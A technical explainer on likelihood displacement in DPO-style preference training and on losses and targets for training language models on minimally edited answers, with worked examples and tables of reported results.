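In a simplified model where all these vectors have one dimension, the output vectors might be −1.5 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the hidden state in the direction of the difference between their vectors, −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. If the hidden state moves by that amount, each word's score changes by 0.5 times its output vector. The starting probabilities in the table are invented.

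| Word | Output vector | Change in score per push | Before | After one push | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −1.5 | −0.75 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| No | −1 | −0.5 | 85% | 80% | 24% |
| Yes | +1 | +0.5 | 5% | 13% | 75% |

Each update makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", so the loss keeps improving. But the model ends up answering "Yes", which appears in neither response. This happens because "No" and "Never" share a direction that represents negation, and subtracting one from the other removes most of it. The remainder happens to point towards "Yes".

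The example leaves out how training changes the output vectors, and those changes favour the preferred word. Razin and colleagues prove that if only those vectors could change, training on a single pair of one-token responses would never lower the preferred token's probability, so the fall has to come from changes to the hidden state.

Their experiments use real models and preference pairs that are almost as simple. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model answers in one token, indicating whether it agrees. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten such prompts.

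| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", and "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
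| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", and "maybe", "no" and "never" |

The falls in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. The largest was harmless because the probability shifted to "yes" in lower case or with a space before it. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The catastrophic cases in the table all involve two words with nearly the same meaning.

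The same geometry can arise when an edit corrects a fact. Suppose a model's output vectors for years lay along a line, with 1859 at 1.0, 1869 at 1.1 and 1879 at 1.2. Preference training on a correction from 1859 to 1869 would push the hidden state by +0.1, which would raise the score of 1879 more than that of 1869. The effect may be much weaker in real models, whose vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the correction still provides no evidence that 1879 is wrong.

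### Which pairs cause the fall

For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_k^{w},\; \sum_{k} h_k^{l} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_k^{w} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_k^w$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts token *k* of the preferred response, and $h_k^l$ is the corresponding state for the rejected response. The score is the overlap between the two responses' summed hidden states, minus the size of the preferred response's sum. It has the same form as the condition for a falling probability, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

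To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by CHES score. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement in all three models. The preferred responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest.

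Razin and colleagues ranked the same pairs by edit distance divided by length, which didn't predict displacement. The preferred responses gained probability in almost every group, and the few decreases were small. Pal and colleagues had shown earlier, in controlled settings, that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement. Both results are compatible with the one-step calculation. A small difference between the responses allows a large shift in probability, but the direction depends on what changed, which edit distance doesn't measure.

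None of the pairs in these experiments came from an editor; they were single tokens from a fixed list, answers from standard preference datasets, or two samples from one model. Even the UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest edit distance may be unlike a long answer paired with a copy that corrects one word. The theorem behind CHES also assumes that the two responses differ starting at the first token, although Razin and colleagues say it is straightforward to extend it to responses that share an opening.

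If CHES does carry over to edits, it matters how an edit changes the answer's length. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of hidden states from different UltraFeedback responses have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. A crude model treats every hidden state as the same unit vector, which makes the score $|y_w|\,(|y_l| - |y_w|)$. Deleting a false 20-token sentence from a 200-token answer then gives 180 × 20 = 3,600, replacing it with a true sentence of equal length gives zero, and adding 20 tokens to the answer gives −4,400, so deletions are the riskiest edits by this measure.

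Training on other pairs in the dataset can also make the edited answer less likely. Kim and colleagues found that one step on a single pair moves both probabilities as intended, but after one step on a whole batch, many of the preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses. Razin and colleagues analyze one way that pairs with single-token answers can interact. If 1869 is the correction in a pair about the canal's opening but the mistake in a pair about the start of digging, training on the second pair will usually lower the probability of 1869 in the first.

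### When training to refuse made a model comply

Displacement made models refuse unsafe requests less often when Razin and colleagues trained them to refuse. The researchers sampled two answers to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and the researchers preferred refusals to other answers. When both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

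The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair is like training on a preference between "No" and "Never", because the shared meaning cancels out and the remaining difference can push the model towards complying. Training only on these pairs still lowered the refusal rate, as did training on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal.

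Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further than the SFT term did. Results were similar with up to 15% of the pairs, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. The filter mostly removed pairs in which both answers were refusals or neither was, so some of its benefit may come from keeping pairs that contrast refusing with complying.

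Such a filter has a drawback for edited data, since it could discard the smallest edits first. The type of edit probably matters more than its size. Polishing the tone of a refusal creates the kind of pair that caused the problem here, while turning a harmful answer into a refusal is a much larger edit but creates the kind of pair that the filter kept.

### Losses that support the edited answer

Other remedies keep all the pairs and change the loss. $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the edited and original answers since training began. The opening that both versions share cancels under DPO, and the table compares this with how four alternatives treat it.

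| Loss | Formula for one pair | Push on the shared opening |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta[\Delta_w-\Delta_l])$ | None |
| DPO-Positive | $-\log\sigma(\beta[\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_w)])$ | Up, while the edited answer is below its starting probability |
| DPO with an SFT term | $-\log\sigma(\beta[\Delta_w-\Delta_l])-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ | Up |
| DPO-Shift | $-\log\sigma(\beta[\Delta_w-f\Delta_l])$, with *f* below 1 | Up |
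| Bounded DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta[\Delta_w-\log(\lambda e^{\Delta_l}+1-\lambda)])$, with λ between 0 and 1 | Up |

All four give up some of the cancellation that makes a small edit precise. In exchange, they support the text around the correction.

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the edited answer's probability falls below its value under the reference model. In the earlier example, the edited answer's log-probability fell by 1 nat and the original's by 4, giving a DPO loss of 0.55 at β = 0.1. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive raises that loss to 0.80. The edited answer can still become less likely, because a larger fall in the original offsets the penalty. If the original falls by 9 nats instead of 4, the loss returns to 0.55. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the rejected response still dominates the loss.

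They object to the SFT term because it is hard to set. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, which are common values, it initially pushes up the preferred response's probability 20 times as hard as DPO does, and its share of the update grows as DPO's weight shrinks. When they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes on a small dataset, the SFT term drove the probability of the preferred responses towards 1 and moved the model far from its reference. DPO-Positive also raised their probability but kept the model close to the reference.

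Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded DPO, limits how much a fall in the original answer's probability can contribute to the gap. At λ = 0.5, this contribution cannot exceed 0.69 nats, however improbable the original answer becomes. They prove that, for a single pair, the preferred answer keeps at least half its reference probability as long as the loss falls at every step.

Preventing displacement had only a modest effect on test scores. Cho and colleagues report these results on the instruction-following test IFEval:

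| Loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 |

Each figure comes from one training run, and with 541 test items the standard error is about 2 points. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often works well in general use, and much of the displacement there may therefore be harmless.

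In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected response's term by a factor *f* slightly below 1. They show that this leaves the preferred response more probable than a DPO step would whenever the two responses' gradients overlap positively, as they did in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. It also usually narrows the gap between the two responses' probabilities. At *f* = 0.95, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 4.5 on the preferred test responses, compared with 19.0 after DPO, which is about 1.4 nats per token lower. But it scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by a model, slightly below DPO's 6.51. The best fixed setting, *f* = 0.9, scored 6.74. When they set *f* to 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

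The method had a much smaller effect in another test. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) compared several losses on Pythia-410M, a small model, and measured the changes in log-probability.

| Training | Gap | Preferred response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
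| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO trains towards a fixed gap, and Cal-DPO pulls the rewards towards fixed targets, so neither keeps widening the gap. The extended SFT stage didn't help, which suggests that fine-tuning on edits before DPO won't prevent displacement unless the loss also changes. OPA-DPO fine-tunes first, but it also adds an anchor term to the loss.

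Mouiche and Bahi attribute the losses among unrelated responses to a "squeezing effect" that Ren and Sutherland had described. When training pushes down a response that is already improbable, most of the freed probability goes to the model's top choice. Under DPO, the top choice's log-probability rose by 5.85 nats. Razin and colleagues dispute that squeezing is enough to explain displacement. In the one-token setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed, with fixed hidden states, the upward push on the preferred token outweighs the squeeze.

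Gated DPO therefore weakens the push on a rejected response once that response has become improbable. It multiplies $\Delta_l$ by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,[s - 0.1]\big)$$

where *s* is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. At *s* = 0.2 the push is almost intact, and at *s* = 0.02 it is nearly gone. This would do little for minimal edits. The original answer is the model's own text, with a typical *s* of about 0.85, so a 200-token answer would have to lose some 430 nats before the gate was half closed. A variant that looks at the least likely tenth of the tokens would also miss a single changed word.

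### Which way to anchor

DPO-Positive and the SFT term assume that the preferred answer ought to become more likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues question this. Suppose a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, and a pair contains an 8 and a 6. The 8 is the better of the two, but making it more likely would make the model worse. Their Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) therefore comes in two versions:

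$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\Delta_w) + \sigma(\beta\Delta_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\beta\Delta_w) - \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_w - \Delta_l]\big)$$

APO-zero pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one more.

At the start of training, APO-zero moves the parameters in the same direction as DPO. The two then diverge because DPO uses one weight for the pair, while APO-zero weights each response separately. Suppose the original answer has lost 30 nats of log-probability and the edited answer's log-probability hasn't changed. At β = 0.1, DPO's push on both answers has shrunk to 9% of its initial strength. Under APO-zero, the push on the original has shrunk to 18%, but the push on the edited answer remains at full strength. If the edited answer has also lost 30 nats, however, APO-zero's push to raise it has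 shrunk to 18% as well.

The choice of loss made a large difference on the CLAIR pairs, which each contain a Llama answer and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it. The table shows changes in MixEval-Hard score (in points) and response length (in characters) relative to the untrained model.

| Loss | June, best checkpoint | June, mean of 18 | August, best checkpoint | August, mean of 18 | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
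| DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 | +966 |
| APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 | +520 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 | +2,559 |

APO-zero beat DPO by 7.1 points on the June questions but by only 0.9 on the August ones, which is within the noise. APO-down did badly on both, perhaps partly because of the opening that the original and edited answers share. In DPO the opening's two contributions cancel, but in APO-down their net effect is to keep pushing down the probability of words that Llama wrote and GPT-4 Turbo left unchanged.

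D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that APO-zero suits preferred answers that are better than the model's usual output, and APO-down suits worse ones. In the pairs from other models, the preferred answers came mostly from weaker models. Results on the June questions fit the rule, with APO-down gaining 2.70 points and APO-zero 0.80. On the August questions the two gains were almost equal, at 4.80 and 4.65.

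The choice between APO-zero and APO-down evidently depends on more than answer quality. GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers should also be better than Llama's usual output, but APO-zero lowered the August score by 4.85 points at best, while APO-down raised it by 1.65.

An edited answer is better than the original, but not necessarily better than what the model usually writes. If the model gives the right year in nine samples out of ten and the editor received the tenth, the edit only restores the usual answer. If the editor worked on answers from an older, weaker version of the model, the edited answers may be worse than what the current version writes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing the anchor separately for each pair, using a reward model's scores. A developer could do this for edits by comparing the edited answer's score with the scores of a few new samples from the current model.

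## Should training target the whole edited answer or only the changed words?

Several of the losses that keep an edited answer from becoming less probable work by raising the probability of the text it shares with the original. SFT on the whole edited answer does this most strongly, because it weights every token equally and most of the words are unchanged. Researchers have therefore tried giving the corrected words extra weight, training on them alone, or ending the training text right after the correction. The choice can greatly affect results. When Yakovleva and colleagues taught a model to follow instructions about its reasoning, training on the edits alone raised compliance from 13% to 87%, while SFT on the same edited texts raised it to only 40%.

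### What SFT does to the unedited words

The model wrote the unedited words itself, so they affect training less than their number suggests. Suppose the policy gives each token *v* a probability *p*(*v*) at some position, and the training text contains a token drawn from those same probabilities. The average push on the parameters is

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(v) = \sum_v \nabla_\theta\, p(v) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

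Each sample pushes the model towards its own wording, but over many samples the pushes cancel.

In practice they don't cancel completely. A training set usually has only a few samples per prompt, and repeated passes teach the model those particular phrasings. Developers also often sample at a temperature below 1 (Yakovleva and colleagues use 0.6), which favours likely tokens. If a model gives one word a probability of 60% and two others 20% each, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 picks the first word 76% of the time. SFT on such samples moves that word's probability from 60% towards 76%, so the model's wording becomes less varied even in places the editor didn't change.

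Training on the unedited words also weakens the signal from the correction, and the text after the correction may now contradict it. Suppose the model wrote that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, "the year digging began". If an editor changes only the year, to 1869, the quoted phrase becomes false, and SFT then trains the model to repeat it.

The main options differ in what they do with each part of the edited answer.

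| Training target | Text before the correction | Corrected words | Text after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Full weight | Full weight | Full weight |
| Weighted segments | Low weight | High weight | Low weight |
| Changed words only | No weight | Full weight | No weight |
| Prefix plus correction | Full weight | Full weight | Left out |

### Extra weight for corrected segments

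*RLHF-V* took the weighted approach in 2023. Annotators corrected false segments in about 1,400 responses from Muffin, a vision-language model. The corrected responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Yu, Yao and colleagues trained on these pairs with dense direct preference optimization (DDPO), which replaces the log-probability of each response in the DPO loss with a weighted average:

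$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in U} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in C} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma|C|$$

*U* is the set of unchanged tokens, *C* is the set of changed ones, and γ = 5 is the weight of each changed token relative to an unchanged one. If 9 of 85 tokens changed, they carry 37% of the total weight instead of 11%. This extra weight matters less in DPO than it would in SFT, because the opening that both versions share already cancels out in plain DPO.

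The main test had 146 questions about images, and people marked the hallucinations in the responses. The table shows the percentage of responses with each kind of hallucination.

| Training | Any kind | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin before training | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary visual questions only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Plain DPO on the corrections | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
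| DDPO on the corrections | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

DDPO beat plain DPO by only three responses out of 146, and it did worse on numbers. The two methods also differ in more than the extra weight DDPO gives corrected tokens, because DDPO divides by *N* and plain DPO doesn't. With β = 0.5, as here, that division makes the update weight *w* fall much more slowly. In the 85-token example, if each of the nine corrected tokens gains 5 nats and nothing else changes, *w* falls only to 0.28, whereas under plain DPO it would be practically zero. The corrections clearly helped, but there is little evidence that the extra weight did. OPA-DPO's sentence weights, a coarser version of the same idea, also made little difference.

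Training on 200 corrected responses lowered the hallucination rate about as much as training on 2,200 ranked pairs from another project. But the corrected responses were originally Muffin's own, while the ranked ones probably came from a different model, so some of the apparent advantage of corrections may come from training Muffin on text closer to what it already produces.

### Training only on the changed words

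Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, gave the unchanged words no weight at all. They collected prompts on which the model Alpaca-7B did badly and a much better reference answer existed. ChatGPT then revised each Alpaca answer as little as possible, using the reference as a guide. A revision took 39 editing operations on average, compared with 76 to turn Alpaca's answer into the reference. Their method, FIGA, aligns the two versions by edit distance and applies the loss

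$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in \text{added}} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_t \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<t}) \;+\; 0.5 \sum_{t \in \text{removed}} \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the revision and $\hat{y}$ the original. The second sum covers only removed words to which the model had given a probability above about 0.55.

| Variant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 31.7 |
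| FIGA | 34.9 |
| Unchanged words also get a weight of 0.3 | 33.0 |
| No penalty on removed words | 34.2 |
| Penalty on all removed words | 28.1 |
| Reference answers in place of revisions | 31.1 |

Adding weight to the unchanged words lowered the average by 1.9 points, but about three quarters of that drop came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where the score fell from 42.0 to 32.2. The MMLU score rose slightly. The benefit of training on revisions rather than reference answers is larger than this effect and appears on more of the tests.

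Penalising every removed word left the model worse than before training, probably because of the form of the penalty. A loss acts on the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose the model gives "1859" a probability of 0.6, "1869" 0.2 and all other tokens together 0.2. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the scores, ignoring constant factors.

| Loss at the changed word | "1869" | "1859" | All others together |
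|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the correction | +0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| DPO on the two words | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Log-probability penalty on the mistake, as in FIGA | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Unlikelihood penalty on the mistake | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.3 |

Cross-entropy on the correction already provides most of the downward push on the mistake, which is consistent with FIGA performing only slightly worse without its penalty. A penalty without a correction raises every alternative in proportion to its probability, so it favours 1879 as well as 1869. FIGA's log-probability penalty and the unlikelihood penalty differ most once the mistake has become rare. When "1859" is down to a probability of 0.01, the log-probability penalty pushes its score down by 0.99 and the unlikelihood penalty by only 0.01. FIGA's penalty therefore pushes hardest on words the model is already unlikely to produce, unless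 a filter prevents this.

SALT, the method in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, uses the unlikelihood form and also raises the probability of the words that the editors kept. The paper reports that SALT beats DPO on the same human edits. In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with GPT models editing hospital discharge summaries. SALT raised Llama 2 7B's factuality score by 2.04%, and DPO raised it by 1.35%. For GPT-2, the gains were 4.64% with SALT and 2.93% with DPO.

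Mishra and colleagues suggest that DPO works poorly on small edits because it rewards many tokens in one version and penalises the same tokens in the other. But these effects largely cancel, so they shouldn't do much harm. SALT may instead do better because it raises the edited summary's own probability, as an SFT term would. The test set has only 128 summaries, so chance could also explain part of the differences.

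### Correcting reasoning one slip at a time

Yakovleva and colleagues apply localised training to long reasoning traces. They use six kinds of instruction from the ReasonIF benchmark, all about how the model reasons rather than what it answers. Examples include reasoning in Chinese, using only capital letters and avoiding commas. Their main model is Qwen3-32B.

Each training example starts with a trace sampled from the model. An editor finds the first violation of the instruction and proposes a minimal replacement. The method keeps only as much of the replacement as is needed to move the model off its original path, so the corrected spans are short. The model then continues from the repaired text, and the editor looks for the next violation. If the trace still violates the instruction after ten rounds, the method discards it.

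For example, a prompt might ask the model to reason in Chinese and answer in English. If the model starts reasoning in English, the editor replaces the opening with a Chinese word or two, and repeats this until the model continues in Chinese. If the model then writes its final answer in Chinese too, the editor makes another edit to switch it back to English. Because the model rewrites all the text that follows an edit, the finished response contains nothing that made sense only with the mistake.

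The loss combines cross-entropy on the corrected tokens *E* with a KL term on the tokens *C* that the model generated after a correction:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid s_t) + \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C}\mathrm{KL}_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt and repaired text up to that point, and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ measures how far the model's next-token distribution has moved from the base model's. In a 1,000-token trace with ten corrected tokens, each corrected token has a weight of 1/10, compared with 1/1,000 in SFT.

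The offline version edits a fixed set of traces from the base model. The online version keeps sampling and editing new traces from the model as it trains. The baselines were SFT on the offline version's edited traces, SFT on complete GPT-5 responses, and GRPO with a reward only for traces that complied in full. The percentages in the table are averages over three training runs for each trained model.

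| Test | Base | SFT on edited traces | SFT on GPT-5 responses | GRPO | Offline edits | Online edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonIF compliance | 13 | 40 | 92 | 64 | 87 | 97 |
| Compliance on new kinds of prompt | 21 | 57 | 97 | 80 | 97 | 95 |
| Compliance with unseen instructions | 2 | 5 | 63 | 30 | 68 | 34 |
| Olympiad mathematics, no instruction | 61 | 61 | 43 | 60 | 57 | 59 |

The unseen instructions required new structures, such as a fixed sequence of labelled sections or a comparison of two approaches. The mathematics test, IMO-AnswerBench, has 400 problems and measures whether training damaged other skills.

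### Which part of the method brings the gain

SFT and the offline version used the same traces, so the gap between 40% and 87% must come from the loss. Unlike SFT, the offline version restricts the loss to the edits and adds a KL term to keep the rest of the model's behaviour in place. When Yakovleva and colleagues removed the KL term, compliance on ReasonIF fell only from 87% to 85%, so restricting the loss to the edits explains almost all of the gain there. But compliance on unseen instructions fell from 68% to 30%, so transfer to new instructions depends heavily on the KL term.

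SFT left the mathematics score at 61%, so reinforcing the unedited words did no visible harm. It seems instead to have diluted the correction until it had little effect, which would be expected if the updates from a model's own words mostly cancel out. SFT on the full traces with extra weight on the edits would test this, but the study doesn't include it.

Imitating GPT-5 raised the ReasonIF score to 92%, higher than offline edits did, but lowered the mathematics score by 18 points. The training had included a KL penalty on ordinary prompts to limit such losses. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between GPT-5's reasoning and Qwen's own. Yu, Yao and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned their model on 1,200 image descriptions by GPT-4V. It mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and its overall hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, close to Muffin's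 original rate.

GRPO's results were very uneven. It reached 100% on reasoning in a requested language but stayed at 0% on reasoning in JSON, a structured data format. GRPO compares each sampled trace with the average reward of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

If every trace in a group fails, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The base model never followed the JSON instruction, so GRPO had nothing to reward, whereas an editor can insert the opening bracket. The base model also never followed the capital-letters instruction, but GRPO averaged 38% on it, with a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. That spread suggests that a few lucky early successes decided the outcome. The study used an all-or-nothing reward, and a reward for partial compliance might have helped.

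The ranking on ReasonIF was similar for the other model tested, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni. Online edits reached 96%, SFT on GPT-5 responses 90%, offline edits 79%, SFT on edited traces 50% and GRPO 13%, compared with 8% before training. The tests of transfer and mathematics used only Qwen.

Most of these instructions have no value in themselves, so Yakovleva and colleagues also tried one that might improve answers, in which the model must draft a response, review it against the user's requirements and revise it if needed. The editor, GPT-5.4, repaired the structure and corrected mistaken reviews and failed revisions. They tested the model on IFEval, where each prompt sets requirements such as avoiding certain words.

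| Requirements in the prompt | Base | Trained, no instruction to review | Trained, told to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, of a kind seen in training | 85 | 89 | 96 |
| Several, including kinds seen in training | 81 | 85 | 85 |
| One, of an unseen kind | 93 | 93 | 91 |
| Several, including unseen kinds | 90 | 89 | 88 |

The trained model followed the procedure in 92% of responses, while the base model never completed it. But the trained model flagged and revised only 18% of its 631 faulty first drafts, and 62% of those revisions worked, so it repaired about one faulty draft in nine. Training on a couple of corrected tokens can evidently teach a model the form of a review much more easily than it can teach the model to spot mistakes.

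### Why the editor works on the model's own traces

The online version resembles DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm from robotics. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses a weakness in copying an expert's demonstrations. A learner that has seen only an expert's driving has never seen the car near the edge of the road, so one small mistake can put it in a situation it wasn't trained for, where it is likely to make another.

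Let *J* be the expected total cost over *T* steps, such as the number of mistakes, and let ε be the learner's error rate per step. If ε is measured in situations the expert reaches, the best general guarantee is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where π* is the expert. If ε is measured in situations that the learner itself reaches, the guarantee becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

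where *u* is the most extra cost that one wrong step can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. With 1,000 steps and one error per 100,000, the first bound allows 10 extra mistakes. If *u* is 5, the second allows 0.05. The advantage disappears if even the expert can't recover from a mistake, because *u* can then be as large as *T*.

In DAgger, the learner acts and the expert labels each step with what the expert would have done. The learner then trains again on all the data collected so far, including the new labels. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on driving in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

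In edit-based training, a situation is the text written so far, and the editor is the expert. SFT on GPT-5 responses corresponds to copying demonstrations, since the model trains on openings that GPT-5 wrote but must later continue from its own. The offline version of edit-based training resembles one round of DAgger, and the online version resembles many.

The guarantee doesn't carry over directly, because the editor repairs each violation before the model continues. Every correction therefore follows compliant text. The model learns to avoid violations but, unlike DAgger's learner, gets no practice in recovering from those it has already made.

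The online version transferred poorly to unseen instructions, scoring 34% compared with 68% offline, and the comparison with DAgger also suggests a reason. Yakovleva and colleagues think that once the model has fixed its common failures, new edits concentrate on the few that remain in the six training categories. DAgger trains on all the data it has collected, whereas the online version prioritizes fresh samples. Keeping more of the early edits might preserve the broader lesson. The offline version also lowered its learning rate over time and the online version didn't, so the source of the edits may not fully explain the gap.

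### One correction per solution

Intervention Training (InT) uses a single correction to prepare a model for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems it can't yet solve. Yang, Bai and colleagues collected about 4,500 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 64 or 128 attempts. For each problem, the model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds its first wrong step and writes a replacement for that step. Most replacements are under 200 tokens, while the solutions average nearly 7,000. More than 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step, so a large part of a failed solution can be sound.

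For 334 of the problems, the researchers tested whether the corrections worked by having the model finish each solution 32 times from different starting points.

| The model continues from | Correct continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The text up to the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| The text including the error | 0.07% | 29 |
| The text plus a correction made without the reference | 0.17% | 47 |
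| The text plus a correction made with the reference | 1.56% | 80 |

The success rate rises about 22-fold, though 98% of the continuations still fail. Removing the wrong step and letting the model try again doesn't help, so the gain comes from the content of the correction.

Yang, Bai and colleagues then used 235 problems to compare which parts of the text to include in SFT. A model trained on the text before the error plus the correction solved 202 of the problems. Leaving out the earlier text reduced this to 162, and adding the successful continuation reduced it to 111.

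The benefit of training on the earlier text seems to conflict with the results on reasoning instructions, where training on the edits alone worked far better than SFT on everything. The KL term may explain the difference. Yang, Bai and colleagues argue that a model trained only on corrections may drift towards different openings, where those corrections no longer apply. Training on the earlier text keeps the openings similar, much as the KL term keeps the model near its base. Yakovleva and colleagues similarly describe SFT on a model's own text as a rough regulariser towards the base model.

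The harm from training on the continuation is harder to explain by dilution, because the text before the error can be just as long. Yang, Bai and colleagues suggest that copying one successful ending discourages the model from exploring others. The continuation is also a rare success, while the text before the error is a typical sample, so the training updates from the continuation's words are less likely to cancel out.

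After SFT, the researchers ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning. The table compares InT with other ways of using the same reference solutions. The averages cover only the four test sets, while the published average also includes the score on the training problems.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench, 40 problems | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) only | 23.5 | 32.0 |
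| SFT on reference solutions, then RL | 11.6 | 21.2 |
| SFT on the model's full rewrites, then RL | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| InT, then RL | 25.6 | 34.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning. InT adds 3 points to the average and 2 points on IMO-AnswerBench, which is less than one problem out of 40. InT's advantage over the other SFT targets is much clearer. Fine-tuning on reference solutions before reinforcement learning lowered scores by nearly 11 points compared with reinforcement learning alone, and fine-tuning on full rewrites lowered them by about 3. The same model wrote the full rewrites and the single-step corrections with access to the same solutions, so the gap between those two is good evidence that replacing less text helps.

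Yang, Bai and colleagues also found that brief SFT on unfamiliar solutions made a model's output more varied, because moving probability from its most likely tokens to unlikely ones initially makes its choices more random. This complicates one argument against full imitation, the warning by Yakovleva and colleagues that SFT on complete traces makes output less varied. Longer training might reverse the effect as the model memorises the new text.

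### How well must the error be located?

A loss applied to only some tokens has to target the right ones. In *Edit, Don't Imitate*, Ye and colleagues train on only the roughly 2% of tokens in wrong answers that their minimally editing teacher singles out, and they use GRPO for correct answers. When they trained on a random 2% of tokens, or on all of them, training collapsed and the model's output became increasingly random. The teacher can see the whole answer and is instructed to preserve what is right, so it gives very high probabilities to words it can copy. Those probabilities reflect the copying rather than anything the model should learn.

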